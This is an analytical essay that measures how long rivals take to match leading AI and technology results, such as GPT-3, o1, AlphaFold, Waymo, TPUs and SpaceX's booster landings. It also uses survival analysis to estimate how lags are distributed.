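Many companies have tried to match the leading language models, whereas hardly anyone tried to repeat AlphaStar, so researchers can measure lags across the field instead of relying on single demonstrations. Rivals took between seven months and two years from May 2020 to match OpenAI's GPT-3, depending on the test. In 2026 the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

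### GPT-3 and its followers

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote for Rethink Priorities in 2022, is the most detailed study of how rivals followed GPT-3. It contains case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", which Cottier defined as generating text by predicting what comes next, using all parameters at every step, and taking at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He added two weaker models because their histories were informative.

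This selection favours projects that succeeded, because a group that ran out of computing power would not meet the definition. Cottier did find one such group, EleutherAI, an independent research collective that set out to copy GPT-3 but could not get enough GPUs and ended up with a much smaller model.

The lag behind GPT-3 depends heavily on the end date.

| Event | Date | Lag from May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
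| DeepMind finishes Gopher, a better model | December 2020 | 7 months |
| Naver announces HyperClova, the first GPT-3-like rival made public | May 2021 | 12 months |
| DeepMind publishes Gopher | December 2021 | 19 months |
| Meta publishes OPT-175B, a deliberate copy | May 2022 | 23 months |
| Anyone can download a clearly better model | Not by mid-November 2022 | Over 29 months |

DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year, so outsiders would have thought DeepMind was much further behind OpenAI than it was. OpenAI had also delayed publishing GPT-3, by about four months on Cottier's estimate. DeepMind's lag was about 11 months, counting from when OpenAI could have published GPT-3.

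OPT-175B only just counts as a match for GPT-3. It was about 2 per cent less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks, and 2 per cent was the largest shortfall Cottier allowed. He calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary.

Meta also spent little of its 23-month lag building its copy of GPT-3. Cottier estimates that Meta took 78 days to produce the trained model and published it four months later, so it must have started about 16 months after GPT-3 appeared.

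### The cost of copying GPT-3

Meta's copy cost far less than the original, according to the estimates from Rethink Priorities. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million (5–33 million) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15–130 million) | $6 million (4–10 million) |
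| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better hardware explains much of the difference. Meta trained OPT on Nvidia's A100 GPU, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI had used. Meta could also use Nvidia's free Megatron-LM software to divide a large model among many GPUs.

Matching GPT-3 became cheaper even as training a leading model became more expensive. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or nearly sixfold over two years. Over a similar period, the cost of the final training run for a GPT-3 equivalent fell to about a seventh of the original.

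In his 2022 study, Cottier estimated that computing made up 87 per cent of the combined cost of computing and salaries for a GPT-3-like model, with a 90 per cent interval from 64 to 98 per cent. He concluded that access to computing power was the main obstacle for followers and expertise the second. But salaries don't measure how hard it is to find people who can train such models. The 87 per cent figure also may not apply to later models, since Cottier and colleagues found that chips and staff were the two largest expenses for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

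Developers trying to match a model could partly make up for a lack of skill with money. Cottier estimated that copying GPT-3 by 2022 with a computing budget of $2 million would have required the staff and hardware of one of the top three to seven AI laboratories. With $10 million, four people with a combined two years of relevant experience might have managed it, because they could afford failed runs and less efficient training.

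Details of the method helped followers much less. The developers in all of Cottier's case studies published their designs and training settings. He estimated that having every setting for a GPT-3-like model saves a follower about 8 per cent of the computing cost, with a 90 per cent interval from 1 to 20 per cent.

### Whether the demonstration helped

Cottier also tried to estimate how much GPT-3's release helped its followers, which a lag alone can't show. His best guess is that the release sped up work on large language models at both DeepMind and Google by six months. If so, DeepMind would otherwise have finished Gopher 13 months after GPT-3's publication instead of seven.

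Cottier based this guess on comments from three researchers, the publicity GPT-3 received, and how far its size exceeded the trend. He estimated that a model trained with as much computing power as GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than experts had expected. DeepMind had already begun scaling up its language models, but one of its researchers, Geoffrey Irving, told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

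The 90 per cent interval is 1 to 18 months, so GPT-3's release could have made very little difference or a very large one. Rethink Priorities notes that many of the study's conclusions rest more on reasoning and intuition than on hard evidence, although Cottier consulted about 30 experts.

His explanation is still plausible. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but had not fully appreciated how useful such models would be or how predictably they improved with size. Seeing such a model work gave them the main thing they lacked. EleutherAI had seen the same results but still lacked the GPUs.

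### GPT-4 and the shorter leads that followed

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 held the top score for 356 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. Epoch AI gives 352 days because it uses the date in Claude 3 Opus's version name, 29 February. From that model's release until June 2026, 17 models held the top score, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days by Epoch AI's count.

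The seven-week figure understates how long rivals take to catch up, because a lead also ends when the same company releases a better model. OpenAI's o3 took the lead on 16 April 2025, followed in turn by the company's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, each of which led for two months or less. OpenAI therefore held the lead for seven months, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November.

A company can lead for seven months while its rivals are less than seven months behind. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with the same score as o3, matching OpenAI's April level in under three months. By then OpenAI had released o3-pro.

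Many changes of leader also depend on small differences. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or less than two points every seven weeks. The uncertainty range for a recent model is often ten points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

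The index doesn't cover models released before 2023, so it cannot show whether GPT-4's long lead was unusual for its time.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It added the full o1 to ChatGPT on 5 December and opened it to developers on 17 December, the date Epoch AI uses. Alibaba, a Chinese internet company, released a preview of its reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on 28 November. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, followed with R1 in January 2025. These dates show how soon rivals released similar models, but those models did not necessarily match OpenAI's.

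By the index, a rival had roughly matched o1 by 24 February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scores about 142, well above o1-mini's 137 and about a point below the full o1. Anthropic's lag was therefore at most five and a half months from the September 2024 demonstration, or about twelve weeks from the full o1's release. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 in late March. The first open-weight model that clearly scored about as high as o1 was DeepSeek's updated R1, released on 28 May, nearly six months after the full o1.

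Anthropic may have reproduced the method much faster than its release date suggests. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, Anthropic spent most of its lag turning a working method into a finished product. The rumour is weak evidence, but gaps this long between finishing and releasing a model do occur, as when Gopher stayed private for a year. OpenAI had probably also finished o1 well before releasing it, so release dates can hide delays on both sides.

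DeepSeek appears to have trained R1 with much less computing power than OpenAI used for o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o with little further training, so the true ratio could be quite different.

### How Epoch AI turns scores into months

To measure the lag of open-weight models, Epoch AI takes the best one available on each day, finds the most recent date on which the leading model was no better, and counts the days between the two dates. The lag is the average of these counts.

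Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. The first closed model to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out. No better open-weight model had appeared by 28 May, and the lag had grown to more than six months.

Those figures are calculated as if the scores were exact. To allow for error, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. On this test, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months, compared with six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

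The 5 per cent rule sets a low bar for followers, since a model that loses 95 per cent of the comparisons still counts as level. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 11. The leading models gain 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap is a lag of about seven months, which is closer to the six-month figure.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, with a gap of about 7 points. The increase since then is too small to show that they are falling further behind.

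All these averages describe the fastest follower on each day, not a typical one. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released four days after Kimi K2.6, scored slightly below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier.

### Different tests and different lags

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a much shorter lag for the same model using another index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It measures the lag from the date a closed model first scored as high. By that measure, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind when it came out in June 2026. The same method gives about seven months with Epoch AI's scores.

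More specialised tests also give longer lags than Epoch AI's headline figure. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber capabilities of open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind. In a September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about 7 months. These results may reflect the particular skills tested, so they don't show that the overall lag has grown since May.

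Benchmark scores can also make followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. The leading companies also do not always release their best models, and the index includes only models with enough public results. Both problems would make the reported gap smaller than the true one.

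Customers may apply a stricter test than either index. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement it caused in January 2025, but that the newer open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a model can match a leader's benchmark scores well before customers find it as useful.

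### American and Chinese models

Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models were on average seven months behind the best American ones between 2023 and late 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

The seven-month lag for Chinese models is not directly comparable with the three-month lag that Epoch AI reported for open-weight models over nearly the same period. For China, Epoch AI counted models as level if their scores were within one point, instead of comparing random samples as it did for open-weight models. American companies such as Meta also released open-weight models, which could shorten the open-weight lag without affecting the Chinese one. By late 2025 the Chinese and open-weight groups largely overlapped, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed.

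The one-point allowance can change a lag by months. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within half a point of OpenAI's o3 on 1 December 2025, seven and a half months after o3's release. The first Chinese model to score higher than o3 seems to have been Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026, nearly two months later.

### A tenfold gap in computing power

Followers have stayed within months of the leaders despite having far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether companies with less computing power could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs. Each approach helps them catch up only if it benefits them more than it benefits the leaders.

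Epoch AI doubts that smaller companies can invent faster than the leaders. A shortage of computing power pushes them to be efficient, and DeepSeek has devised notable techniques. But testing new methods takes a lot of computing power, and the leaders can pay researchers more. Salaries for junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

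Copying methods gives smaller companies little advantage, because the leaders can copy them in return, especially when the smaller companies publish their models. Companies that copy must also still do much of the work themselves. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use far more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply follow another company's methods.

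Training on a rival's outputs is the most promising of the three. A follower sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. People often call this distillation, although the term originally meant training on all the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers in this way.

The amount of data needed is small by the standards of language models. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models in this way. Anthropic's accusation implies that MiniMax collected at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange were 10,000 tokens long, which is only a guess, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as DeepSeek used.

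DeepSeek's smaller models show how much of the original model's performance a copy can keep. The table gives their scores on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one set of difficult science questions (GPQA). Size is the number of parameters a model uses at each step.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy trained from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
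| Copy trained from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Copy trained from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter copy scores almost as high as R1 on MATH but more than 20 points lower on GPQA. Measuring the lag on MATH alone would therefore understate it.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that, across a broad range of skills, training on the outputs of a leader's model reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. The follower probably also has to train its model by trial and error, which takes more computing power and specialised software. Leaders could further limit this method by keeping their best models private or offering them only to selected customers.

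Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the computing power probably cannot catch up, although it doesn't rule this out. One weakness in the argument is that separate savings multiply. If training on leaders' outputs cut a follower's computing needs by a factor of 4, and copying their methods cut them by a further factor of 2.5, together they would offset a tenfold gap. But this would happen only if the leaders made no similar savings, and they also copy rivals and train small models on the outputs of large ones.

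A follower can still reach the leader's old level with much less computing power. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Estimates listed by Epoch AI suggest that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as many operations, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Using more computing power doesn't guarantee a lead. Grok 4 scored three points lower than GPT-5, even though Epoch AI's equally speculative estimate of its training operations is more than seven times the GPT-5 figure.

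Epoch AI suspects that the gap in capabilities has stayed fairly steady because the gap in computing power has too. American companies are now building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's co-founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

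## Which features slowed imitation

Rivals matched GraphCast's accuracy in under four months, but seem not to have repeated AlphaStar's best result in more than seven years. Some rivals lacked computing power, private data, special hardware, tacit knowledge or the leader's full method. Others had to make many parts work together in daily operation, or had to prove safety and win permits, and a few had little reason to try.

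In the table, "major" means that a feature probably explains much of the lag for some followers, and "minor" means that it probably delayed them somewhat. A dash means there is little sign that the feature mattered, and a question mark means too little is known to say. These ratings are rough judgments from the case histories.

| Leader's result and start date | Lag and test | Compute | Private data | Special hardware | Integration and operations | Tacit knowledge | Undisclosed method | Proof of safety or permits | Weak motive |
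|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, October 2019 | Over 7 years: Grandmaster with all three races | Major | – | – | – | Minor | – | Minor | Major |
| Waymo, October 2020 | 1.3 to 5.3 years: driverless service open to the public | ? | Major | Minor | Major | Minor | Minor | Major | Minor |
| TPUs for training, early 2018 | About 4½ years: Amazon rents out its own | – | – | Major | Major | Minor | Minor | – | Major |
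| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | About 2 years: FoldBench antibodies | Major | Minor | – | – | Major | Minor | – | – |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | At least 1½ years: equal accuracy | Minor | Minor | – | – | Minor | Major | – | Major |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 7 months: better model finished; 23 months: copy published | Major | Minor | – | – | Minor | Minor | – | Major |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | At most 12 months: olympiad medal standard | ? | – | – | – | ? | Minor | – | – |
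| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 6½ months: beating top professionals | Major | – | – | – | – | Minor | – | – |
| o1, September 2024 | At most 5½ months: Epoch Capabilities Index | – | – | – | – | – | Minor | – | – |
| GraphCast, December 2022 | Under 4 months: forecast accuracy | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Some cases with undisclosed methods had short lags and others had long ones, so secrecy alone can't explain the long lags. Integration and operations are a major obstacle only for taxis and TPUs, and both cases have other major obstacles. Eight features, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, and the ten cases here cover very few of them. Comparing similar cases is more useful than counting the marks, although even similar cases usually differ in several ways.

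### How much disclosure helped

Rivals took longer to match AlphaFold 3 than AlphaFold 2, even though DeepMind disclosed more at its launch. For seven and a half months after DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, rivals had only an outline of the method. OpenFold matched AlphaFold 2 no earlier than about a year after DeepMind published the full method. DeepMind released a long description of AlphaFold 3 at launch, but 22 months later the OpenFold team knew of no reproduction that equalled it on every kind of molecule.

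Access to the finished program may explain part of the difference. OpenFold could train its copy of AlphaFold 2 partly on the original's predictions, while DeepMind put much tighter limits on AlphaFold 3. But AlphaFold 3 was also harder to match, because it handles more kinds of molecule and copies of it took more computing power to train. The two cases show that a written description doesn't guarantee that rivals will catch up quickly, but they don't show how much time freer access would have saved.

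The value of disclosure also depends on who receives it. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code for GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished its smaller model two months sooner (90 per cent interval one to six months), while Meta would have finished OPT only two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). He attributed the difference to Meta's greater experience and skill. Two weeks is a tiny part of Meta's 23-month lag, so secrecy about code can't have been the main cause of the delay.

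### Know-how and chip skill

Uber hired people who had helped build Google's car but, unlike Waymo, never opened a driverless service. Uber left the business before it was clear whether these hires had saved it time.

Missing details probably slowed imitation more for AlphaFold 3 than for robotaxis. A rival that found the details of AlphaFold 3 could check a corrected copy on a computer, but a robotaxi company that knows its rival's whole design still has to test its own car on the road.

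Nvidia was much faster than Google's cloud rivals. It launched a processor with large matrix-multiplying capacity a year after Google announced the TPU, while Amazon took about four and a half years to follow Google in renting out a training chip. Nvidia's experience in designing chips may explain the difference, but it had also very likely begun its design before Google's announcement. It also had a stronger motive, because chips are its main business and the cloud companies could buy them from Nvidia.

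A lack of skill doesn't explain Microsoft's delay well. Microsoft was already running neural networks on reprogrammable chips in 2015, but was slower than Amazon and Meta to announce its own AI chip. Amazon missed the date for its training chip, which is better evidence that the work was hard.

### Computing power as a threshold

DeepMind finished Gopher about nine months before Meta began work on OPT. Both companies had enough computing power to match GPT-3, and DeepMind chose to use nearly twice as much as OpenAI had used. Most of the gap between the two companies came from their different start dates, so it is weak evidence about the effect of computing power.

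Google took about 18 months to produce a model better than GPT-3. Cottier gives a similar explanation for this, that Google was paying less attention than DeepMind to what larger language models could do. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most sped up followers, ahead of donated computing power and free software tools.

Meta and EleutherAI provide better evidence on whether a lack of computing power slowed imitation, because both set out to copy GPT-3. CoreWeave, a cloud company, gave EleutherAI free computing, but only enough for about a third of the operations used to train GPT-3. Sid Black, who contributed most to the training, estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only computing power. Cottier suspected this was overconfident, since a full-scale attempt would probably have exposed new problems.

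The amount of computing a follower needs also falls over time. In March 2022 DeepMind published a better way to balance a model's size against the amount of training text, which cut the cost of reaching GPT-3's level roughly threefold. By December Cottier thought that EleutherAI could probably reach that level. Computing power therefore acts mostly as a threshold. A group below it may have to wait for costs to drop, while a company above it can finish early or late for other reasons.

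### Explanations that remain tangled

Weak motive best explains most of the StarCraft gap and the years in which Meta and Microsoft weren't building AI chips. It doesn't explain the AlphaFold 3 gap, because drug companies had a strong reason to support an alternative and rivals still needed about two years to overtake it on antibodies. Missing details and a shortage of computing power probably both contributed, but nobody has measured their effects separately.

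For driverless taxis, it is hard to separate the effects of private data, proof of safety and operating experience, because a company gets all three by running a driverless fleet. Tesla is the most useful exception because it had far more ordinary driving data than Waymo but opened a driverless service more than five years later, which shows that such data was not enough. We can't tell what else Tesla needed most, because it also didn't use lidar or detailed maps.

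### Whether Alphabet's money explains the long leads

Waymo, DeepMind and the TPU all belong to Alphabet, so their long leads might come from having an owner that can fund a project for a decade without a return, regardless of the technology involved.

Patient funding does not guarantee a long lead. Alphabet also owned DeepMind when DeepMind produced its results in Go, weather forecasting and olympiad mathematics, which rivals matched within about a year. Some of Waymo's rivals had rich owners too. Amazon kept funding Zoox, which still opened nearly five years after Waymo. But Uber, Argo AI and Cruise lost their owners' support, and we can't tell from these cases whether Waymo would have kept its lead if Alphabet had also withdrawn its support.

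### Reusable rockets

Rocket landing offers a further check from outside Alphabet and AI. On 21 December 2015, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, landed an orbital rocket's booster upright for the first time, after launching 11 satellites, as Fortune (2015) reported. The booster, or first stage, does the early lifting and then separates. Landing it lets a company use it again instead of building a new one for every flight.

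Rivals took 9.9 years to match the first landing of an orbital booster. Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin became the second company to land one on 13 November 2025, with its New Glenn rocket, according to Via Satellite (2025).

A state-owned Chinese company recovered the booster of its Long March 10B on 10 July 2026, 10.6 years after SpaceX's landing. According to Xinhua's *China achieves first-ever controlled rocket recovery in Long March-10B maiden flight* (2026), a net on a platform at sea caught the booster, so the recovery was controlled but differed from SpaceX's landing. The Chinese start-up LandSpace landed its Zhuque-3 booster on 19 August 2026, 10.7 years after SpaceX's landing.

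LandSpace's lag would be longer under a stricter test. Scientific American's *China successfully lands its Zhuque-3 rocket, rivaling Blue Origin and SpaceX* (2026) lists Zhuque-3's capacity as 14.2 tonnes to low orbit, compared with 22.8 tonnes for SpaceX's Falcon 9. LandSpace aims to fly each booster up to 20 times, while one Falcon 9 booster had already flown 36 times by July 2026.

Blue Origin had patient funding. Bezos founded it in 2000, two years before Musk founded SpaceX, and had reportedly invested more than $10 billion in it by 2023. In 2018 he spoke of judging its success over "a couple of hundred years", according to *How Important Is Blue Origin’s Second New Glenn Launch?* (2025), an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

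Blue Origin had also landed a booster, New Shepard's, on 23 November 2015, four weeks before SpaceX's success (heise online, *Heavy-lift Booster*, 2025). But New Shepard only flies straight up to space and back down, without putting anything into orbit.

Blue Origin still needed an orbital rocket. It began work on the rocket's engine in 2011, and the engine first flew in January 2024, on another company's rocket. New Glenn reached orbit in January 2025, five years late according to TechSpot (2025). Its booster failed to land on that flight but succeeded on the next, ten months later. More than nine years of the ten-year lag had therefore passed before Blue Origin had an orbital booster to land. If New Glenn had first flown on time and landed its booster ten months later, the lag would have been about five years.

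SpaceX had been able to practise much earlier. Scientific American's *SpaceX Successfully Lands Rocket and Sets a Course for Mars* describes short test hops in 2012 and 2013, up to 744 metres high, followed by landing attempts during orbital flights. SpaceX could also test landings on launches for paying customers. CSIS contrasts SpaceX's willingness to fail quickly and learn from it with Blue Origin's more measured approach. That may explain some of the delay, but we can't tell how much from the dates.

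### Why European companies did not try sooner

European rocket makers were slow partly because they saw little profit in reuse. De Selding reports in *ArianeGroup* that the company's new president said it wouldn't make its Ariane 6 rocket reusable even if it had all the technology, because SpaceX's approach depends on many launches a year. Polytechnique Insights adds that Europe had set up its factories to build about a dozen Ariane 6 rockets a year, and reuse would leave them with fewer to build.

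Timing also mattered, because the European Space Agency adopted the Ariane 6 design in December 2014, a year before SpaceX's landing. SpaceNews reports no plans to make it reusable. In European Spaceflight's *Europe will Introduce a Reusable Launch Vehicle in the 2030s*, the head of Arianespace, which sells Ariane launches, says he expects Ariane 6 to fly for more than ten years before a reusable successor arrives. If he is right, Europe will lag by at least 14 years, and much of that delay will have been by choice.

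Other established companies wanted reusable rockets. Quartz reports that United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, included reusable stages in its plans after appointing a new chief executive in 2014. According to CSIS, only SpaceX and Blue Origin had landed an orbital booster by November 2025.

The rocket case shows that a leader outside Alphabet can keep a ten-year lead, even over a company with a very patient owner. Like the other cases, it was chosen because imitation was slow, so it doesn't show how often leads last this long. Alphabet's money may still have lengthened Waymo's lead.

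### Delays that money can shorten

By spending more, a company can greatly shorten work that it can divide among many machines, such as playing the millions of games a copy of AlphaGo Zero had to learn from. It can also buy more computing power for training or hire more people to prepare data.

It is less help when one step depends on the result of another. Suppose Birch, the invented hotel-robot company, needs three successive versions of its robot arm. Each takes eight months to design and make, and Birch can't start the next until tests have shown what is wrong with the current one. Testing a version means cleaning 120,000 rooms. At 20 rooms a day, one robot would need 6,000 days, or about 200 months. With n robots, the whole project takes:

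3 × (8 + 200/n) months

Birch needs 84 months with ten robots, 30 with 100, and nearly 25 with 1,000. No number of robots can bring the total down to 24 months, because robots can clean different rooms at the same time but Birch has to make the three versions one after another. It could build all three at once, but then the third would not benefit from tests of the other two.

Know-how can save more time than extra equipment. If Birch hires an engineer who already knows what is wrong with the first version, it can skip that version and finish in 20 months instead of 30 with 100 robots. Buying 900 more robots would save only about five months.

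Other jobs may cost Birch money without delaying it. A permit that takes 12 months causes no delay if Birch applies at the start, because it will arrive long before the robot is ready, but it adds a year if the city accepts applications only after all the tests. Likewise, the marks in the feature table can't be added up to give a lag, because a major obstacle may add no time if the follower can deal with it while something slower is under way.

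### Road miles, chip generations and training runs

A company can shorten testing somewhat by running a larger fleet, but it can't responsibly start with a large one. Suppose it runs ten cars until it has shown that their crash rate is no higher than human drivers', then 100 cars until it has shown the same for injuries, and then 1,000 cars until it has shown the same for deaths. The three stages would take about nine, two and 15 months, using Kalra and Paddock's mileages and assuming clean records and cars that drive day and night at 25 miles an hour.

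The total is 26 months. Starting with 1,000 cars would cut that to 15 months, but would put many unproven cars on the road. A real company would need longer, because some of its cars would have crashes and a serious fault could send it back to an earlier stage.

Building and testing a fleet of self-driving cars takes much longer than training a finished language model, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. Language-model developers can also run many experiments at once and discard the failures. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice-president, told Axios that software in the physical world has no refresh button and that its makers have to live with the consequences of mistakes.

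Chip generations take longer to develop. Google took 15 months to develop its first TPU, and Amazon's second training chip came more than two years after its first. With more money, Amazon could have developed several designs at once, but it would still have had to make a chip before learning from how customers used it.

The minimum time for such steps starts when the follower begins work, which may be well before the demonstration, as it probably was for Nvidia. Blue Origin began work on its engine more than four years before SpaceX's landing. If it had waited until then to start and worked at the same pace, it would not have landed a booster until about 2030.

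## What the slow cases imply for estimates of lag

The lags in the feature table range from under four months to over seven years, so their average would be a poor guide to any one of them. The average would also depend on which cases someone chose to study and how they counted the unfinished ones. A forecaster can learn more by asking how often long lags happen and how much they would matter to the decision at hand.

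### A survival estimate from eight cases

Doctors face the same difficulty with unfinished cases when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method. Applied to AI, it estimates the share of leads that last beyond a given time. The share falls only when a rival matches a leader. If n leads are unmatched just before that moment and d of them end, then:

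new share = old share × (1 − d/n)

The table takes one case from each of eight fields. If a lag is known only to be "under" or "at most" some figure, the table uses that figure. An unfinished case counts towards n only for as long as it is known to have been unmatched.

| Leader's result | Lag in months | Leads unmatched just before | Change in share | Share still unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
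| GraphCast | 4 | 8 | × 7/8 | 87.5% |
| o1 | 5.5 | 7 | × 6/7 | 75% |
| AlphaGo Zero | 6.5 | 6 | × 5/6 | 62.5% |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 12 | 5 | × 4/5 | 50% |
| Waymo's public driverless service | 21 | 4 | × 3/4 | 37.5% |
| AlphaFold 3, on every kind of molecule | Over 22 | 3 | None; drops out | 37.5% |
| TPUs for training | 54 | 2 | × 1/2 | 18.75% |
| AlphaStar | Over 86 | 1 | None; drops out | 18.75% |

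Waymo's lag is measured to the opening of Baidu's service because Cruise's earlier service was more limited. The data for AlphaFold 3 end in March 2026, when OpenFold reported that no copy had fully matched it.

The six finished cases average 17 months. Including the two unfinished cases at their current lengths raises the average to 26 months. The Kaplan–Meier average is the area under the curve of the last column plotted against time. Up to month 86, it is 32 months, nearly twice the average of the finished cases. This is a minimum, because almost a fifth of the leads are still unmatched at that point. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* explains that the full average can be estimated without extrapolation only if the curve reaches zero.

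The median is much less certain than it looks, because the curve stays at exactly 50 per cent from month 12 to month 21. Any figure in that range could be called the median, although 12 is the usual choice.

Changing what counts as a match in a single case also changes the estimates substantially. If matching Waymo requires showing equal safety, which no rival has done, the 21-month lag becomes a 74-month lag that has not yet ended. The average lag, counted up to month 86, then rises from 32 months to 41, and the curve stays at 50 per cent until month 54.

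Clark and colleagues warn that the method works only if cases that drop out unfinished are as likely to end later as the cases that remain, which is doubtful here. When AlphaFold 3 drops out, the calculation gives it the same prospects as TPUs and AlphaStar, which implies an even chance that it will stay unmatched beyond month 54. But its copies were already close to matching it in March 2026. By contrast, hardly anyone is still trying to match AlphaStar, so it may never be matched.

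Even if these eight cases were a random sample, they would give only a very imprecise estimate of how often a lead lasts more than a year. Four of the eight did, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 16 to 84 per cent.

This sample favours slow cases. yaroslavvb charted 23 open-weight models that each beat every earlier one, and the widest lag behind a closed model was 9.8 months. Adding those 23 lags to the eight in this sample would cut the share of leads that last beyond a year from 50 per cent to 13. But yaroslavvb's selection is biased the other way, because it includes only models that had already caught up with something. Neither percentage is a usable estimate of how often leads last that long.

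### Mostly months, sometimes years

The evidence fits two groups of lags better than one typical lag. Rivals match most advances within months but take years to match a minority. The boundary isn't sharp, since Baidu's lag of 21 months falls between the two groups, but treating them separately avoids the worst errors of averaging them together.

The table shows how estimates of lag change as the share of slow cases grows, assuming that fast lags are spread evenly between 2 and 10 months and slow ones between 3 and 7 years.

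| Share of slow cases | Mean lag | Median lag | Chance that a lead lasts over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months | 0% |
| 10% | 11.4 months | 6.4 months | 10% |
| 20% | 16.8 months | 7 months | 20% |

In the example, making a fifth of cases slow nearly triples the mean lag but raises the median by one month. The median therefore barely reflects the slow cases, while the mean falls between ten months and three years, where there are no cases at all. A forecast of "probably six months, but a one-in-ten chance of about five years" is more useful than either figure alone.

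The forecast should also change as a lead lasts. If one advance in ten is slow, and eight months have passed without a match, three-quarters of the fast cases would already have ended. The chance that this one is slow is then:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25) ≈ 31 per cent

The expected wait from that point is about 17 months, longer than the 11 months expected at the start. The expected remaining wait grows as a lead lasts, at least until the lead is clearly one of the slow cases.

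Nobody knows the share of slow cases, and a single share for all of AI would be of limited use because the causes of delay differ. A forecaster should put the chance of a long lag much higher for a robot that needs road tests than for a change in how companies train chatbots.

### What a lag means in capability

A year's lag matters more when the leader is improving quickly. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, and the AI Futures Project uses these measurements in its model for forecasting AI milestones. If that length doubles every D months, a follower L months behind can complete tasks that are shorter than the leader's by a factor of 2^(L/D).

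| Lag | Factor if the length doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 64 | 11 |

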